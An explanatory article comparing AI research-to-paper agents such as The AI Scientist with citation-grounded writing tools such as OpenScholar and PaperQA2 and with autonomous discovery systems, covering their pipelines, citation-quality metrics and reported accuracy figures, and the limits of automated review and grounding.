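# Automated research-to-paper agents for machine learning, compared with writing assistants and autonomous discovery systems

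## Three kinds of research system and how to tell them apart

Research-to-paper agents are AI systems that carry out a machine learning study and write the paper reporting it. A person supplies a starting point, anything from a broad topic to a specific hypothesis, and gets back a manuscript in conference format, usually with the code and results behind it. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun et al., 2026) dates the shift to such systems to 2024, when The AI Scientist combined idea generation, experiments, writing and a simulated review in one pipeline. Most earlier systems handled a single task.

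Two related kinds of system are citation-grounded writing tools and autonomous discovery systems. The writing tools draft or edit scholarly text and link its statements to published work, but they don't run experiments. Discovery systems search for a finding, such as a hypothesis, algorithm or proof, and either leave the paper to people or treat it as optional. The label "AI scientist" doesn't help much in telling these systems apart, because developers use it both for systems that write papers and for systems that look for discoveries.

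Automated research is older than language models. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, the Robot Scientist that King and colleagues built in the 2000s. Adam represented competing hypotheses about yeast genes in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King considers it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own.

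### Models, agents, scaffolds and runs

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict text. By itself it only takes in and produces text, so it can write a Python script but can't run one. An agent is a language model working in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program executes it, the output goes back to the model, and the model writes the next command. Research code rarely works on the first attempt, and the loop lets the model read an error message and try again.

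The scaffold is the program around the model. It provides the tools (a literature search, a Python interpreter, a folder of files), stores what the model will need later, holds the instructions and sets the order of work. Many scaffolds divide the work among several named agents, such as a planner, a coder and a reviewer, but these may all be the same model with different instructions, so a reader learns very little from the number of agents. The choice of model matters a great deal, because putting a newer model into an old scaffold can change the work it produces.

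A run is one complete execution of a system, from the starting input to the final output. Two runs from the same input can produce different papers, so a single good paper is weak evidence of what the system usually produces. It helps to know how many runs there were and who chose the one presented. The files a run produces (plans, code, logs, tables, drafts) are its artifacts.

### From question to reviewed paper

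A graduate student might spend a week or two on a small study of whether label smoothing harms a classifier's confidence estimates. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into categories and attaches a confidence to each answer. Its confidence estimates are good, or "well calibrated", if about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Label smoothing is a common training technique that sets the target for the correct category at, for example, 90% instead of 100% and spreads the rest over the other categories.

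That is the question. Next comes the literature, since somebody may have answered it already. Then the student writes code to train the classifier with and without the trick, and runs the experiments, perhaps five networks each way from different random starting points, because a single pair could differ by luck. To measure calibration she sorts the answers on unseen test photographs into bins by confidence and computes

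calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and the other two terms are the share of right answers and the average confidence in that bin. Zero is the best possible value. Figures and text come last.

All of these steps happen on a computer, so machine learning was an obvious place to try automating research. The steps also depend on one another. A mistake in the code becomes a wrong number in a table, then a claim in the abstract, and readers can't detect it from the prose. Kong and colleagues note that generated code can run without errors while implementing the wrong algorithm.

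Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, such as the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Several reviewers, mostly researchers who submit papers themselves, read and score each manuscript, and an area chair weighs their reviews and recommends a decision. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews. The conference accepted 5,355 papers, which is 27.4% of the valid submissions but 39% of the 13,763 that reached a decision, because many others were withdrawn. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that a similar share was accepted, 24.52% of 21,575 submissions. Reviewers mainly judge the manuscript. They may look at the code if it is attached, but they aren't normally expected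 to rerun the experiments.

A workshop is a smaller meeting on one topic, attached to a conference, with its own organizers and reviewers. Workshops welcome preliminary work and usually accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference does. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals to hold workshops, but that rate doesn't measure how hard it is to get a paper into one. A paper "accepted at an ICLR workshop" has not passed ICLR's main review, and press accounts of machine-written papers don't always make this distinction.

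### Four questions

*pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026), a technical report on a research-to-paper agent of the same name, compares systems by what scholarly product they produce, what they can act on, and what check stops errors from accumulating. A comparison should also include what a person must supply at the start, because two systems can look equally independent even when one began from a bare topic and the other from a hypothesis that an expert had spent months on.

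| | Citation-grounded writing tool | Research-to-paper agent | Autonomous discovery system |
|---|---|---|---|
| What comes out | Text with references, from a paragraph to a full draft | A manuscript about work the system did | A hypothesis, algorithm, proof or finding |
| What it can act on | The draft and a store of publications | Code, data and computing time, as well as the draft | Whatever the search covers: programs, formulas, datasets, sometimes laboratory equipment |
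| What check limits errors | Whether the source exists and supports the sentence | Code that runs, an automated reviewer, tests on the files, people at some points | A score, proof checker or measurement where the field has one, expert judgment where it doesn't |
| What a person supplies | Notes, claims and results | A topic, dataset or hypothesis | An objective, often with a dataset or a way to score attempts |

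The question about checks is the hardest to answer from a system's own description. Abdelmoneum and colleagues point out that many successes of agentic search had a bounded domain, a short wait for each result and an automatic measure of success. A research paper has none of these to the same degree. No formula can quickly measure a finished paper's value, so designers use substitutes such as a simulated reviewer.

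*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between systems that feed results back into the next step. The loop is validated if something outside the system, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, decides whether a hypothesis needs revision. It is mechanical if the system's own metric merely triggers another attempt. Of the nine closed-loop systems in the sample, seven were mechanical, and for one more the developers claimed a loop without outside evidence. The only validated loop belonged to a materials-science platform from 2020, before language-model agents existed.

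### One study, three systems

Suppose first that the student has trained her ten networks and wants help with the writing. She gives a citation-grounded writing tool her table of calibration errors and a page of notes. The tool searches for papers on label smoothing and calibration, drafts an introduction and a related-work section, and attaches a reference to each statement about earlier research. It may find a paper that reached the opposite result before a reviewer does. The tool produces only text and doesn't check her code, so if the code measured calibration on the training photographs instead of the test photographs, the draft will report the wrong number.

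A research-to-paper agent would receive the question itself, in a sentence or two, perhaps with a starter script and a cap on computing time. It would search the literature, plan the comparison, write the code, train the networks, compute the errors, draw the plots and write the manuscript, which it would return with a folder of artifacts. The mix-up between training and test photographs would now be the system's own mistake. Checking that the code runs would not catch it, and neither would an automated reviewer that reads only the manuscript and finds a plausible number there. A person or another program would have to inspect the code. The agent would also have made choices that the student would otherwise have made and remembered, such as which dataset to use, how many networks to train and whether to tune the learning rate separately for each condition.

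An autonomous discovery system that optimizes a score can't answer "does it harm?" directly, so the student has to recast her question as a search for the training recipe with the lowest calibration error. She supplies a script, the metric and a time limit for each attempt. The system edits the script, trains, keeps the changes that lower the error, and after some hundreds of attempts returns a better script and a log. Perhaps the best recipe has no label smoothing, but that only hints at an answer to her original question, since a dozen other things changed along the way. Unless she also sets a minimum accuracy, a good enough search may find a classifier that always names the most common category, with a confidence equal to that category's share of the photographs. Such a classifier has a calibration error of zero but is useless.

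### Cases that strain the definitions

Google's PaperOrchestra is a writing tool, not a research-to-paper agent, because it doesn't run experiments. It is unusually complete for a writing tool, producing a full manuscript with plots, diagrams and a bibliography. Its inputs are a summary of the idea, a log of finished experimental results, the conference's template and guidelines, and optionally some figures (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026). The system looks up each candidate reference in Semantic Scholar, a database of publications, and discards those it can't match. It then revises the draft, going back to the previous version if a simulated reviewer's score drops.

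The distinction matters when interpreting PaperOrchestra's evaluation scores, which are evidence only about writing because the underlying research was human work that had already passed peer review. Song and colleagues used a language model to reconstruct idea summaries and result logs from 200 papers accepted at leading conferences, and the system wrote new manuscripts from them. For the half that came from CVPR, a computer vision conference, one automated reviewer accepted 84% of the new manuscripts and 86% of the originals, while a stricter one accepted 48% and 71%.

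Autoresearch, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is a discovery system because its product is improved code. Its agent had one file to edit and one metric to improve. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days on the code that trains a small language model, and found 20 changes that made training faster. The agent wrote no paper, although it ran more experiments than most papers contain.

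*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) describes data-to-paper, a system that starts from a dataset a person provides, forms hypotheses, writes and runs analysis code, and writes a paper. Song and colleagues classify it as a standalone writer that turns structured results into text, whereas Abdelmoneum and colleagues count it among the research-to-paper agents. Judged by what it can act on, it is a research-to-paper agent, because it runs the statistical analysis itself. However, it is limited to the data a person supplies. Given a file of stored predictions from the student's ten networks, it could compare their calibration but couldn't train another network.

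Kosmos is the hardest of these cases to classify. A scientist gives it an objective and a dataset, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours, running data analyses and literature searches in parallel. It then issues three or four reports, in which every statement cites either a publication or the code that produced it. This is very close to what data-to-paper does, but *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) presents the output as discoveries, which human experts checked with their own analyses. Kosmos belongs with the discovery systems because its reports deliver findings to scientists, who decide what to do with them. Somebody who submitted one of the reports to a journal unchanged would be using Kosmos as a research-to-paper agent.

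Kosmos also shows that a citation behind each sentence is only a partial check on accuracy. Expert evaluators judged 102 statements from three reports and found 79.4% accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined the two into an interpretation, which are the ones a scientist would most want to rely on.

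Other systems do work that falls between the categories. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the researcher brings an idea and a plan, the agent runs successive experiments without waiting for approval, and the researcher gets a structured report. Whether that report counts as a manuscript depends on how much rewriting it needs before submission. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) observes that some products commonly described as assistants already act like agents, and treats assistants and agents as points on a continuum of autonomy.

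Systems could instead be ranked by autonomy, but such rankings are hard to reproduce. Ding and colleagues sorted systems into levels, from assistive tools to open-ended research, and had a second person independently label ten of them. The two labelers agreed on the autonomy level for only half, but they agreed 90% of the time on which artifacts the developers had released. The second labeler worked from abstracts alone, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people agree more readily about concrete facts than about degrees of independence. The four questions are mostly about concrete facts. They also guard against mistaking the number of steps a system covers for scientific autonomy, an error *AutoResearch AI* (2026) warns about. A pipeline may cover every step from literature to manuscript and still need a person to judge whether the result is valid or new. King similarly argues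 that a language model that writes a research paper is not necessarily an AI scientist.

### Exploration first or provenance first

Research-to-paper agents also differ in what they prioritize. Abdelmoneum and colleagues call a design exploration-first if it emphasizes autonomous search through ideas and experiments before writing, and provenance-first if it emphasizes tracing the text back to its evidence. The AI Scientist and its successor are their main examples of exploration-first design, and data-to-paper is their clearest example of provenance-first design.

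In the calibration study, an exploration-first agent that was free to change topics might find nothing interesting about label smoothing, test nineteen other training tricks, and write its paper about the one with the most striking effect. Suppose that none of the twenty tricks has a real effect and that each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Someone who read only the paper would see one impressive result and not the other nineteen tests. A provenance-first agent would probably examine fewer tricks, and would link each number in the manuscript to the code that computed it so that readers could trace it.

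A complete record doesn't make a study interesting or correct. The student's mix-up between training and test photographs would be traceable in the record, but somebody would still have to look for it. A system can also combine search with a full record, as pAI/MSc does with an optional search over proof strategies that saves every branch to disk. Search produces surprising results, but they are hard to believe without a record of the failed attempts. Ding and colleagues found disclosures of how the reported results were selected for 16 of the 24 working systems they examined, though this count is rough because their two labelers agreed on this item only 60% of the time. For the other eight, a reader can't tell whether the test in the paper was the only one run or the best of many.

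## Writing tools that ground their text in citations

A language model that writes without retrieving sources can produce a reference list in which most of the papers don't exist. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He et al., 2024) tested several models by having them answer research questions and list their sources. Of the references GPT-4o gave, 79% in computer science and 95% in biomedicine didn't exist. Citation-grounded writing tools retrieve real papers and have the model write from them, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. A statement is grounded if the tool has linked it to a passage that supports it.

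### From a question to a cited answer

OpenScholar, a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the University of Washington and others, answers questions about the literature in a few paragraphs. For example, the student from the calibration study could ask it what researchers know about label smoothing and confidence estimates.

Asai and colleagues built an index before any user asked a question. They split 45 million open-access papers into 250-word blocks and attached each paper's title to its blocks, which gave 234 million passages. A small neural network then turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar content.

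When the question arrives, the same network turns it into an embedding, and the program retrieves the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest. Because this search matches content, it can find a passage about "softened targets" that never uses the phrase "label smoothing". The program also runs keyword searches on Semantic Scholar and a web search of academic sites.

Similar content is only a rough guide to relevance, since a passage may discuss calibration at length without mentioning label smoothing. A second network, the reranker, processes the question together with each candidate passage and scores how well they match. The program keeps at most three passages from any one paper, gives extra weight to papers with many citations, and passes the top ten passages to the language model.

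The model drafts an answer with a numbered citation at each claim. It then writes up to three comments on its draft, for example that the answer covers image classifiers but leaves out language models. If material is missing, the model includes a new search query with the comment and uses the results to revise the draft. Finally, it looks for uncited claims that need a source and adds citations from the passages it has already retrieved. The same model therefore writes and checks the text, and in this last step it finds sources for sentences it has already written, although the method was meant to base the sentences on sources from the start.

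### Searching before or during the writing

OpenScholar does most of its searching before it drafts, but in a long text some of the need for citations only becomes clear during the writing. In *ScholarCopilot*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model to search mid-sentence. Wherever a citation belongs, the model emits a special marker and stops writing. The search query is the model's internal representation of that marker, a vector that reflects everything written so far. The program finds the closest papers and adds their abstracts or key excerpts to the model's input, and the model resumes writing. The user can also step in to request or change a citation.

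The model learned to write and to search at the same time, from 500,000 computer science papers. For the searching, training minimized

L = −log [ exp(sim(q, d⁺)) / (exp(sim(q, d⁺)) + Σ exp(sim(q, d⁻))) ]

where q is the marker's vector, d⁺ is the vector of the paper that the human authors cited at that point, each d⁻ belongs to some other paper, and sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The loss is small only if the marker lies much closer to the right paper than to the wrong ones. The hardest wrong ones are papers that the same article cites elsewhere.

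On 1,000 test papers, ScholarCopilot's top-ranked citation matched the one in the paper 40.1% of the time, compared with 15.0% for a general-purpose embedding model and 9.8% for BM25, a standard keyword-search formula. The two baselines received only the last sentence before the citation because they performed worse with more text. A mismatch isn't always a bad citation, since several papers may support the same sentence. In a user study, all ten students rated ScholarCopilot's citations above ChatGPT's, though they gave ScholarCopilot only 2.5 out of 5 for innovation.

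An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT both ways. On questions answerable from Wikipedia, the cited passages fully supported 74% of its statements when it received the passages before writing and 58% when it searched as it wrote. Gao and colleagues found that detailed search queries are hard to write without having seen any passages. That difficulty may not apply to ScholarCopilot, which doesn't have to word its queries and was trained for the task, whereas ChatGPT was only given instructions.

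The most useful arrangement may be to search first and allow another search later. PaperQA2, a literature agent from the research organization FutureHouse, decides when to search again. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, found that a version with a fixed sequence of steps was significantly less accurate. In its most accurate runs, the agent averaged only about 1.3 searches per question.

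### Citation recall and citation precision

Gao and colleagues also built ALCE, a benchmark that introduced the field's two usual measures of citation quality. Both use a language-inference model to judge whether a passage entails a statement, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must accept the statement.

Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. A statement counts as fully supported if it has at least one citation and the cited passages together entail it.

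Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their statements. A citation scores 1 if its statement is fully supported and the citation isn't irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. A citation is irrelevant if the cited passage can't support the statement alone and the other citations still support the statement without it.

Suppose a tool drafts four sentences for the student, with six citations to five imaginary papers, A to E.

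| Statement | Citations | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers have tested label smoothing on images and on translation. | A (images), B (translation) | Yes, jointly | 2 |
| It improved calibration on images. | A | Yes | 1 |
| It moves part of the target to the other categories. | C (explains this), D (a different technique) | Yes, from C | 1 |
| It always harms calibration in large models. | E (harm in one large model) | No | 0 |

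Three of the four statements have full support, so recall is 75%. Four of the six citations count, so precision is 67%. Many papers combine the two into F1, which is 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision), or 71% here. Paper E partly supports the last sentence, but ALCE doesn't count partial support.

The term "citation recall" can mislead because the measure covers only the sentences in the draft. A draft could cite one minor paper, omit the fifty that matter and still score 100%.

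The automatic judge matches human annotators fairly well, agreeing with them 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. It can be too strict, since Asai and colleagues found that a sentence without a citation often has its source cited in an adjacent sentence. A tool could also earn an almost perfect citation score by copying out the top search result and citing it, so ALCE scores fluency and correctness as well. A high score on either doesn't guarantee good citations. On everyday "why" and "how" questions, ChatGPT answered more correctly from memory, giving 18.6% of the expected claims, against 12.0% when it used retrieved passages. But when a program added citations to the answers from memory, they supported only 15.5% of the statements, against 51.1% for the answers written from passages.

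Those 2023 scores are now out of date. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision on ALCE for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from 2024. A small add-on trained to place citations raised the model's precision to 65.9% but lowered its recall to 54.8%. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends both measures to sources that include more than text.

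### How well OpenScholar and PaperQA2 did

Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on expert-written questions. On 100 computer science questions that require several papers to answer, GPT-4o alone scored 45.0 for correctness and 0.1 for citation F1. With the OpenScholar pipeline, the same model scored 57.7 and 39.5. A much smaller model trained on the pipeline's output scored 51.1 and 47.9.

Asai and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, and citation quality fell most without the reranker. Citation F1 dropped from 39.5 to 22.9 for the GPT-4o version and from 47.9 to 28.2 for the small one. Removing the self-written comments lowered the GPT-4o version's score by 8.5 points but slightly raised the small model's.

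Experts also compared OpenScholar's answers with 108 answers by PhD students and postdoctoral researchers, who had spent almost an hour on each. They preferred the GPT-4o version's answer to the human one 70% of the time and the small model's answer 51% of the time, compared with 32% for GPT-4o without retrieval. The GPT-4o version's answers were 2.4 times as long as the human ones, which might have swayed the judges, but answers shortened to roughly human length still won or tied in 75% of cases. Of the 59 judges' explanations that Asai and colleagues analyzed, 29% mentioned coverage and 9% mentioned citations. The preferences are therefore good evidence that the answers were informative, but weak evidence that the citations supported their claims. Some judges complained that the answers cited outdated or unrepresentative papers.

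PaperQA2 is more selective about the text it uses. After a keyword search, it ranks passages, has a language model summarize each one in light of the question and score its relevance, and answers from the best summaries. It can also follow citations backward and forward from a useful paper. Skarlinski and colleagues tested it on 248 multiple-choice biology questions whose answers appear in the body of a recent paper but not in its abstract. PaperQA2 was right on 85.2% of the questions it chose to answer, compared with 73.8% for people who had or were studying for a doctorate and were given about a week and a cash reward for right answers. Skarlinski and colleagues call this figure precision, but it is unrelated to citation precision. Over all questions, PaperQA2 scored 66.0% and the people scored 67.7%. PaperQA2's advantage therefore came from being better at choosing which questions to decline,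 and it declined 22% of them.

In a second test, closer to writing, a system built on PaperQA2 wrote 240 encyclopedia articles about human genes. Experts graded statements from these and from the matching Wikipedia articles without knowing which was which. The cited source failed to support 13.5% of the system's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Of the system's 23 unsupported statements, 12 were reasoning errors, such as overextending a finding, and 10 cited the wrong source for a claim that another source probably supported. Wikipedia is a lower standard than an expert's review article, but the comparison shows that human-written text with footnotes also has many bad citations.

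These results come from 2024 models. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced that *Nature* had accepted the OpenScholar paper and described the work that followed. The computer science questions became part of a larger benchmark, AstaBench, and the system led to the report writer in Ai2's research assistant, Asta. A newer project, DR Tulu, adds multi-step search for longer reports. The announcement gives no scores for these successors. Research agents also use such tools as components. The therapy-discovery agent in *Medea* screens papers and passes them to OpenScholar for a written synthesis, and The AI Scientist runs its own citation search.

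### Assistants inside the editor

Many machine learning researchers write on Overleaf, a website where coauthors edit a shared manuscript in the typesetting language LaTeX. Several assistants work inside Overleaf, so writers don't have to copy text to a chatbot and back. Abdelmoneum and colleagues name OverleafCopilot as one such assistant. *PaperDebugger* (2025) presents a later one, a browser extension that criticizes a draft, finds related papers and edits the text through a "diff", which shows exactly which words are removed and added.

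*PaperMentor* (2026) describes a tool that comments on the text and leaves the rewriting to the author. The author picks a model and a target conference, and can add example papers. After a minute or two, comments appear in Overleaf's review panel, each attached to a highlighted passage. OpenAI's Prism is closer to a style editor. Song and colleagues group it with assistants that are good at polishing and local changes but typically need structured input or human guidance, and that don't turn raw experimental logs into a full paper.

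A small stylistic edit can change a paper's claim, as when "may reduce calibration error" becomes "reduces calibration error". A diff at least shows the author the change. Most of the evidence for these tools is about how much people use them. *PaperDebugger* reports sustained activity on real writing projects, which suggests that people find the extension convenient but doesn't show whether their papers became more accurate. Its developers used it to polish parts of their own paper and state that AI generated none of the scientific content.

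### Drafting a whole paper from notes and results

PaperOrchestra, a Google system, goes furthest in this direction. It turns a researcher's idea summary and experimental log into a full manuscript. One agent plans the figures, the literature search and the contents of each section. A second then draws the plots and diagrams while a third finds papers and drafts the introduction and related work. A fourth writes the remaining sections and builds the tables from numbers in the log, and a fifth revises the manuscript. The process takes about 40 minutes and 60 to 70 language model calls.

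PaperOrchestra's manuscripts cited 46 to 48 papers on average, compared with about 59 in the human-written originals and 10 to 14 in manuscripts from two simpler AI pipelines. Song and colleagues had a language model sort the originals' references into essential and merely useful ones. PaperOrchestra found between 54% and 65% of the essential papers, depending on the conference and the judging model, and about 16% of the merely useful ones. A researcher who relied on it alone would miss many of the essential papers that the original authors cited, including those for baselines and datasets.

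Eleven AI researchers compared manuscripts for 40 papers. They clearly preferred PaperOrchestra's literature reviews to those of the simpler pipelines, but those reviews won or tied only 43% of comparisons with the human originals. An automated judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored PaperOrchestra's reviews above the human ones, by 78.3 points to 71.1 for the computer vision papers. Its judgments of literature reviews barely correlated with the researchers' (0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). According to Song and colleagues, automated judges score rigid formatting highly, while experts want dense facts and a line of argument. Automated scores for literature reviews therefore deserve little weight unless people have checked them.

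The system produced better papers when the researcher gave it a detailed idea summary, including definitions and equations, than when it had only a sketch of the idea. Papers written from the detailed summary won 43% to 56% of automated comparisons and lost 18% to 24%. The literature reviews were about equally good either way, so finding related work seems to need less input from the researcher than explaining the method does.

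### What grounding can and can't check

A model that summarizes the literature may cite a study that doesn't exist, credit a finding to the wrong study, or write from its training data instead of the papers it retrieved, as *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* points out. Looking up each title in a database, as PaperOrchestra does, catches invented studies. Comparing each sentence with the passage it cites can catch a finding credited to the wrong study. Text written from training data is harder to catch, because it passes this check whenever the tool can find a passage that agrees with it.

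Real papers often don't support the claims they are cited for. OpenScholar's small model cited no nonexistent papers in the test where GPT-4o invented most of its references, but its citation F1, which measures how well citations support the text, was only 47.9 on the computer science questions. A tool that advertises "verified citations" may have checked only that the papers exist.

A sentence can match the passage it cites and still be false, because the source can be wrong. Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2 to compare claims in 93 biology papers with the rest of the literature. It flagged an average of 2.34 contradictions per paper, and experts agreed with 70% of them. In one case, a paper stated that a gene variant had a positive effect on brain structure in people with schizophrenia, but a later paper found that the variant's effects on the brain aggravate the risk of the disease.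 If a draft repeated the first claim and cited only the earlier paper, that sentence would still get full marks for citation accuracy.

Citations cannot support new results. If label smoothing raised calibration error in the student's ten networks, no earlier publication contains that result, so the support has to come from her code and logs. Without them, a writing tool can invent results. Wang and colleagues print an introduction that ScholarCopilot wrote for a paper about generating images from text. Its references look sound, but it also includes a claim that the proposed method achieved state-of-the-art scores, and the example contains no experiment. Wang and colleagues praise the text's coherence and criticize some repetition, but they do not mention the invented result.

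PaperOrchestra reduces this risk by taking its numbers from the log. Comparing the draft with the log would catch a copying error, but not a mistake already in the log.

### Who keeps the scientific decisions

These limits can be an advantage, because a tool that runs no experiments leaves the researcher to choose the question, design the test and interpret the result. Kong and colleagues find AI strongest on structured tasks with retrieved sources and fragile on new ideas and scientific judgment, so this division of labor gives AI the work it does best. It is also clearer who is responsible for the paper. Song and colleagues call PaperOrchestra an assistive tool that can't claim authorship, and hold the researchers accountable for every claim in the manuscript. Abdelmoneum and colleagues, whose agent does much more of the research, still leave people to judge whether citations are faithful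 to their sources.

However, a researcher can be responsible for a text without having examined it closely. Kong and colleagues warn that fluent manuscripts can conceal unsupported claims, and experiments on these tools offer some indirect support for that concern. Experts evaluating OpenScholar spent about five minutes on each comparison, which is too little time to read the cited papers. PaperOrchestra's revision step raised simulated acceptance rates by 19 and 22 percentage points, although the experiments behind the papers stayed the same. The model that scored the improvement had also guided the revisions, so the size of the gain is doubtful, but some gain is plausible because better prose makes the same evidence look stronger.

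None of these studies measured whether researchers check less when a tool writes the draft. The risk that they do probably grows with the amount of text the tool produces at once. An author who gets a comment in the margin still has to write the sentence, and one who gets a diff can judge a single change. An author who gets a complete paper after 40 minutes would need days to read its nearly fifty references, and she no longer has to read any of them to produce the paper.

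## How The AI Scientist goes from idea to manuscript

The AI Scientist also delivers a complete paper, but it chooses the question and runs the experiments as well. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, developed it with researchers at the University of Oxford, the University of British Columbia and the Vector Institute, and released the first version in 2024. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) presented a second version that needs less starting material. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, covers both versions. A longer edition of the article, published under the same title (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), adds the prompts, the settings and annotated examples of the output.

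Both versions of The AI Scientist generate ideas, run experiments, write a manuscript and put it through an automated review. For the experiments, the template-based version of 2024 edits working code that a person supplies, while the template-free version of 2025 writes its own.

### Proposing ideas and checking that they are new

The template-based version of The AI Scientist starts with a template, a small program that trains a model on a standard task, such as predicting the next character in Shakespeare. It prompts a language model with this code and an archive of all the ideas so far for a new idea, which can vary or extend earlier ones. It adds each new idea to the archive with a name, a title, an outline of the experiment, and the language model's own scores from 1 to 10 for how interesting, feasible and novel the idea is.

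The AI Scientist next checks whether each idea is new. The model searches Semantic Scholar, gets the ten best matches with their abstracts, and either searches again or decides whether the idea is novel, within ten rounds. The system discards ideas that overlap heavily with published work. Lu and colleagues list web access as a second tool for this check.

Yamada and colleagues print 50 ideas that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, generated about "grokking", in which a network's accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after it has fitted its training data. The list suggests that both the model's scores and the novelty filter are weak. The model gave 48 of the 50 ideas a 9 for interestingness, so the score hardly ranks them. Ideas 15 and 46 have the same name and both propose tracking mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, during grokking. Both passed the filter because it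 compares ideas with the literature, not with each other.

The template-free version has the model write something closer to a grant proposal, with a short hypothesis, related work, an abstract, a list of experiments, and risks and limitations. The model must search the literature at least once before finalizing the proposal, so the search can shape the idea as well as rule it out. But one search is a weak check on novelty, and the same model proposes the idea and judges whether it is new. Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that the system can write a whole paper without detecting that someone has already explored the idea. They also found that a human team had published a study with a very similar core idea after the system proposed it, and had carried it out better.

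### Editing a working template

The template supplies a working script and its baseline results, so the system only has to make changes and test their effects. Sakana AI gives open-source code from earlier research as an example of a starting point. The model plans up to five experiments. Aider, an open-source coding assistant, edits the script for the first one, and the system runs it for at most two hours. If the script crashes, Aider gets the error message and tries again, up to four times. The model then takes notes on the results and goes on to the next experiment, which starts from the previous experiment's code.

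A poor early choice therefore affects every later step. Yamada and colleagues (2025) report that this procedure often led to short-sighted experiments.

In one run, the code worked but didn't implement the idea. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to improve a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step. It gave the network one branch for the overall shape of the data and another for fine detail, which was supposed to work on an enlarged version of the input. But the detail branch used only the first two numbers of the enlarged input, and the original input already had two, so the enlargement did nothing useful. The generated data still improved by up to 12.8% on the paper's main measure, and the manuscript attributed this to the two scales. Yamada and colleagues suspect that the network had instead become something like a mixture of experts, in which different parts of a network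 specialize. Noticing this takes some knowledge of diffusion models, and the automated reviewer only partly caught it.

### Searching a tree of experiments

The template-free version has no working code to start from, so it makes many attempts and keeps them in a tree. The developers adapted this method from AIDE, an earlier coding agent. Each attempt is a node, and each revision of it is a child node. A node stores the plan, the script, any error message, the running time, and the metrics. It also stores a language model's critique of the code, the plotting script, the figures with comments on them, and a label of "buggy" or "non-buggy".

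The search goes like this:

1. A language model writes a plan and a complete Python script.
2. The system runs the script for up to an hour. If the script crashes, the node gets the label "buggy" and stores the error message.
3. If the script finishes, the system plots the saved results, and a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) criticizes the plots. A missing legend or a misleading chart also makes the node "buggy".
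4. The system picks several nodes to extend. With a preset probability it picks a buggy node and asks the model for a repair. Otherwise it picks the working node that a language model finds most promising, based on its metrics, training curves and plots, and asks for an improvement.
5. The new scripts run in parallel, and the cycle repeats until the stage ends.

A bad change now spoils one branch instead of the rest of the study. For the workshop papers, the developers set the probability in step 4 to 1, so the system repaired broken nodes whenever it could, and they limited repairs to a depth of three. In later runs they used a probability of 0.2 and a depth limit of four, which leaves more of the budget for improving scripts that already work.

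The whole procedure happens four times, once for each stage of the study.

| Stage | Work | When it ends | Nodes allotted for the workshop papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First working version | A simple implementation of the idea | A script runs without errors | 21 |
| 2. Tuning | Settings such as the learning rate | Training settles and the code runs on at least two datasets | 12 |
| 3. Research agenda | The experiments the idea calls for | The budget runs out | 12 |
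| 4. Ablations | Removing or changing one component at a time to see how much it matters | The budget runs out | 12 |

At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best node, and that node's script becomes the root of the next tree. The system reruns the chosen experiment with different random seeds so that the paper can report an average and a standard deviation. The rule for leaving stage 2 isn't entirely clear. According to the supplement by Yamada and colleagues, the system moves on once the code beats a baseline on metrics that the language model chose right after proposing the idea. A script could meet this condition on one dataset before its training had converged.

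One run from August 2025 shows how the stages build on each other. The idea was to penalize an image classifier for relying on color when color is misleading. In stage 1, the system tested the penalty on colored handwritten digits. In stage 2, it varied the learning rate, batch size and training length, and added colored pictures of clothing. It introduced tinted photographs and a stronger network in stage 3. In stage 4, it tested, among other things, what happens when the strength of the color clue changes during training.

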